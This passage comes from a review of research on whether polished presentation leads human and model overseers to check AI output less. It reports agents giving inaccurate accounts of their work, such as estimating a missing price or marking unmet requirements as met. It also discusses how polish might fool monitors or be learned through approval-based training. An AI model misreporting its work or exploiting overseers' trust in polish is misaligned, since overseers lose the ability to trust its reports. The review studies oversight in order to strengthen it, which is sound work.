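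Lee and colleagues had no comparison group with untidy charts, so the study can't show that clarity caused the trust or the lack of checking. People without training may not know how to check a chart. Bad design also misled some participants. Of the 11 factually wrong conclusions they wrote down, 10 came from charts that were cluttered, badly designed or unusable. These participants needed better charts, and making the charts plainer would not have solved the problem.

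### The same reasoning in different formats

The experiment in *HoT* (2025) comes closest to the missing one. The paper introduces a way to make language models highlight the facts they use. The researchers showed 63 students model-written answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, with the reasoning spelled out. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw highlights on the key facts and on the places where the answer used them, while the others saw the same text without highlights. Each student judged ten answers, with at most two minutes for each.

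| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on right answers | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Correct verdicts on wrong answers | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

The highlights made students quicker and more willing to accept an answer. If the two groups were about the same size, the 17-point drop on wrong answers is probably not due to chance, but the gain of nearly 6 points on right answers could easily be.

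If we take the percentages at face value, such highlights would increase the students' total number of correct verdicts only if more than about 75% of the AI's answers were right. The researchers expect a net benefit in practice because models are right more often than not, but an overseer's main job is to catch the wrong answers.

These results fit the idea that people check well-presented text less and so miss more errors. But nobody asked the students how well they had understood the answers, so something other than overestimated understanding may explain the results. For example, highlighted facts look a little like citations, and students may have taken them as a sign that the answer had support.

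In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with similar material. Each of 125 students checked ten solutions to school math problems in one of four formats. The three new formats listed the numbers in the problem, gave each variable its own color and had buttons for stepping through the reasoning.

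| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty steps located | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 65 seconds |
| Text in highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 60 seconds |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60 seconds |
| Graph linking the steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 58 seconds |

Each new format beat plain text significantly on both measures of accuracy, while the differences in time between pairs of formats were not significant. (Zhou and colleagues report an identical overall test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is probably a slip. The comparisons between pairs of formats have their own statistics.)

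Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. A format that only made students more suspicious would therefore have raised their scores. But being more suspicious wouldn't help students find the faulty step, and they found it much more often with the graph.

Highlights may have done harm in *HoT* but not in Zhou and colleagues' study because the tasks differed. Students in *HoT* only had to say whether the answer was right, while Zhou and colleagues asked students to name the faulty step, which gave them a reason to look at every step. Zhou and colleagues also set no time limit and used solutions with planted errors, whereas the errors in *HoT* were the models' own and may have been harder to spot. If the task made the difference, an overseer who must point to the line of code that a critique refers to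 would be harder to mislead than one who only has to accept or reject the critique.

Another visual tool, the interactive interface *ExCritique* (2026), also helped people find errors in AI-written explanations. Participants who used it identified more problematic explanations than those who used a baseline tool.

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked marketing and sales professionals to look for shortcomings in descriptions of data analyses that an AI system had carried out. They warned the participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to the best performers. They then split the descriptions into clearly separate steps for a second group, but the neater layout did little to help.

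The separate steps substantially helped people notice only one of the flaws, and it was fairly obvious. The AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Eight of the 9 people who saw separate steps noticed this, compared with 5 of the 10 who read ordinary paragraphs. With groups this small, even that difference could be due to chance. People who saw the steps described the AI's method more completely, often following its outline. They seem to have remembered more of the text without getting much better at spotting its flaws.

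### Summaries of what an agent did

AI agents take many steps to complete tasks such as comparing prices across several websites, and the full record of those steps is often too long to read comfortably. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies on how to present such records, each with 12 participants who were all employees of a large technology company.

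In the first study, participants gave tasks to an agent and reviewed its work in the existing interface. One task was to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the price of a youth ticket because it couldn't find one, and only three of those participants noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary for finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text justified the answer and linked to screenshots. A checklist showed which of the task's requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed.

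| Summary | Wrong answers detected | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can make this mistake easy, because it may show that the agent visited sensible sites in a sensible order but not that it misread a price. Participants using the checklist took the longest and went back to the full record more often than those using the other summaries. The checklist may have worked better partly because it was less satisfying on its own.

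However, each design had its own three tasks, so the flowchart may have had the hardest errors to find. The percentages for wrong answers also represent only 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments.

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record, added highlights and links, and compared this interface with the original one. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the original (*g* = −0.65). Accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73% (*g* = 0.18). When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 (*g* = 0.85).

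These are rough estimates. The 95% interval for the effect on confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, and the one for speed includes zero. The published averages imply that participants found 13 of 24 errors with each interface, so the new one did not help them catch more. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that they accepted with the new interface but had rejected with the original.

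With the original interface, participants who accepted a wrong answer were less confident on average (3.6) than those who accepted a right one (about 5). With the new interface, the two groups were about equally confident (4.8 and 4.7). Rechecking only the answers they felt unsure about would therefore have helped overseers somewhat with the original interface, but not with the new one. This resembles a loss of relative accuracy, but it rests on only 11 missed errors in each condition, so it needs repeating with many more people.

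The new interface also differed in more than polish. The researchers wrote its annotations by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green check mark. They suspect that the check marks contributed to the higher confidence. A false check mark is decoration, but it also gives people wrong information, which would probably mislead them in plain text too.

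### Verdicts, explanations and evidence

A critique normally includes a verdict, which may influence overseers more than the layout does. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports an early experiment in which people judged whether claims were true using ChatGPT's explanations. When the explanation was right, their accuracy was 87%, compared with 61% for people without help. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 35%, compared with 49%. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with correct ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which explanations needed more attention.

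Researchers at Google DeepMind looked for a kind of help without this drawback. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups. They focused on the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about, on which its verdicts were right only about 60% of the time.

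Unaided raters were correct on 71.3% of the sentences that the assistant got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did significantly better when the assistant was right (79.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0%). Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were correct about 85% of the time when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The same happened when raters saw only a verdict and confidence level. A verdict alone did not cause a significant drop.

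All the raters who got help had read warnings that it could be misleading. Practice didn't protect them either. In a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. But on the difficult sentences, the quotations no longer helped, and the complete output made raters less accurate than they were without help. Perhaps following a wrong verdict hurt practiced raters' accuracy more because their own judgment had improved.

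Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested another kind of help on 191 questions about which a model was unsure. The model gave people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and their accuracy rose from 28% to 38%. Accuracy rose by 17 points when the model's suggestion was right and by 5 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong. People mostly benefited by adopting good suggestions and did not get reliably better at catching bad ones. They didn't get worse at this either, possibly because two competing answers are less persuasive than one. In a similar condition in the study by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw arguments for opposite verdicts neither relied too much on the assistant nor benefited from it.

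These experiments on verdicts show that people can accept wrong advice, but not that polish makes this more likely, because none of them changed only the layout. They also suggest that a critique is easier for an overseer to check when it quotes the faulty line of code than when it offers only a confident verdict to accept.

### When a model does the checking

Companies increasingly use language models to check other models' work, and these overseers can err in the opposite direction. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant had recommended a restaurant. In one, the user wanted an inexpensive French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The overseer saw the options, some customer reviews and the assistant's choice, which it had to accept or reject. Each wrong recommendation broke exactly one requirement, and one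 of the reviews always revealed the problem.

The researchers varied the *procedural trace*, an account of the steps the assistant supposedly took. Some recommendations had no trace, some had a short one, and others had a detailed one in which the assistant claimed to have checked every requirement. In the most elaborate version, the assistant also claimed to have rechecked the specific requirement that a wrong recommendation violated.

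Model overseers rejected over 99% of the wrong recommendations whatever the trace, and nearly always named the right fault, so elaborate traces did not seem to make them more gullible. However, they also rejected more *correct* recommendations when the trace was elaborate. Across all five models, the rate rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with the most elaborate one. For the most susceptible model, Qwen3-Next-80B, it rose from 58% to 96%. Two versions of Claude Opus changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

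Some of these mistakes happened because the reviews didn't name the restaurant they were about. In about 60% of the wrong rejections, the model's stated reason was that it couldn't match the reviews to the options. This reason no longer appeared once the reviews were labeled, but Qwen's rate of wrong rejections still rose from 25% to 65% as the trace became more elaborate. A longer list of claimed checks may make some models require proof of every claim.

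The trace's length was probably not the cause, because Qwen rejected slightly fewer correct recommendations with the longest version than with the next longest. Chen and colleagues calculate that adding a detailed trace would be worthwhile only if missing an error were about fifteen times as bad as wrongly rejecting a correct recommendation.

This is good evidence that not every overseer becomes too trusting. It applies less to subtle errors, since the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always on the screen and the models had almost no room to get worse at finding it. The traces also came from the system under review, not an independent critic, and their added detail was extra claims rather than headings or pictures. Chen and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks.

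### Training on approval

Polish would become a larger problem if developers trained models on overseers' approval. Jain and colleagues warn that when people can no longer judge AI output reliably, their feedback may reward output that only looks good. If overseers gave more approval to a polished but wrong critique than to a plain and correct one, the model would learn to produce the polished kind.

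There is some evidence that presentation influences approval. In the experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, evaluators gave padded peer reviews higher ratings, and reward models tend to prefer long answers and lists. Presentation also sways AI reviewers of scientific papers. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) changed only the presentation of papers and raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 1.21 points, while repeated reviews of the same paper typically differed by less than 0.3. One AI reviewer criticized a paper for using only two datasets. After a revision described them as "complementary data regimes", the criticism softened and the same two datasets appeared among the paper's strengths.

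No experiment appears to have trained a model on overseers' approval and measured whether its critiques became more polished and less often correct as training went on. The result would depend on what else developers reward. If they check whether a reported bug was real and reward the model accordingly, polish alone raises its reward much less. The incentive to favor polish over correctness is strongest where nobody later finds out whether a critique was right.

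### How checking AI work differs from studying a text

Overseers are often experts, so they may be harder to mislead than the students in the experiments on pictures, most of whom were new to the topic. A programmer, for example, may notice at once that a neat critique is empty. But people need critiques most when the work is hard for them to judge, and Ackerman and colleagues found that useless illustrations misled even highly able students when the problems were hard enough.

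Overseers may also have less time than students in an experiment, who read only a handful of texts. An overseer might get hundreds of critiques a week and look for reasons to move on quickly. But an overseer may also have to repair a program that fails after they approved it, whereas a student loses nothing by misjudging a text. If overseers hear about such failures, they can learn which critiques to distrust.

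The most important difference is that an overseer can run the program and see whether the bug exists, while a student has to answer from memory or from the text. The result of running it doesn't depend on how well the overseer thinks they have understood the critique, so a feeling of understanding can do harm only if it leads them to skip this check. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants could use a web browser, and many did the agent's task themselves. The researchers think this may have evened out accuracy between the two interfaces.

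Polish might also lose its effect once every critique has it. In the experiments on trivia claims, photos made claims more believable only when other claims had no photo. If an AI system always writes in the same tidy format, overseers have no plainer critiques from it for comparison. It is uncertain whether this would also weaken the effect of polish on how much readers think they have understood, since that effect seems to depend less on comparison.

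Finally, a good diagram can make checking easier. For example, it might show which functions in a program call which, with the faulty call marked, so that an overseer can compare it with the code. Removing all visuals from critiques would remove this help too.

### How many more wrong critiques might pass

An invented example shows how large the problem could be if the inference held. Suppose overseers' ratings of how well they understand plain critiques follow a bell curve, and they don't check a critique if its rating is more than 0.5 standard deviations above average. They would then leave about 31% of these critiques unchecked.

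Suppose that polish raises every judgment by 0.4 standard deviations, about as much as diagrams raised students' predicted test scores in the larger chemistry study. The overseers' cutoff is then only 0.1 standard deviations above the new average, so 46% of critiques go unchecked. Of 30 wrong critiques, about 14 pass unchecked instead of 9. With an increase of 0.22, the uncertain estimate for decorative pictures in test questions, about 12 pass, and the confidence interval around that estimate gives a range of 7 to 17.

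The example assumes that overseers find wrong critiques as easy to understand as right ones. If wrong critiques were harder to follow, so that overseers' judgments of their own understanding averaged 0.5 standard deviations lower, only about 5 of the 30 would pass unchecked in plain text, and about 8 if those judgments rose by 0.4 standard deviations. Both numbers are smaller than in the original example, but the proportional increase is larger.

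Checking also doesn't catch every error. Participants in the third study of agents found only about half, even though looking for errors was their only task. The table shows how many of the 30 wrong critiques overseers would accept in total, including those they check without finding the mistake.

| Increase in judged understanding | Pass unchecked | Accepted if checking finds every mistake | Accepted if checking finds half |
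|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| 0.22 standard deviations | 12 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.4 standard deviations | 14 | 14 | 22 |

When checking is only half effective, polish leads overseers to accept about two more mistakes instead of about five, because many of the critiques they stop checking would have fooled them anyway. Better checking would then do more good than plainer critiques.

By the same calculation, a useful diagram could offset the overconfidence it causes. With an increase of 0.4, overseers would accept no more wrong critiques than with plain text if the diagram also raised the share of mistakes they find when checking from 50% to about 64%. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the graph raised the share of faulty steps students located by 19 percentage points.
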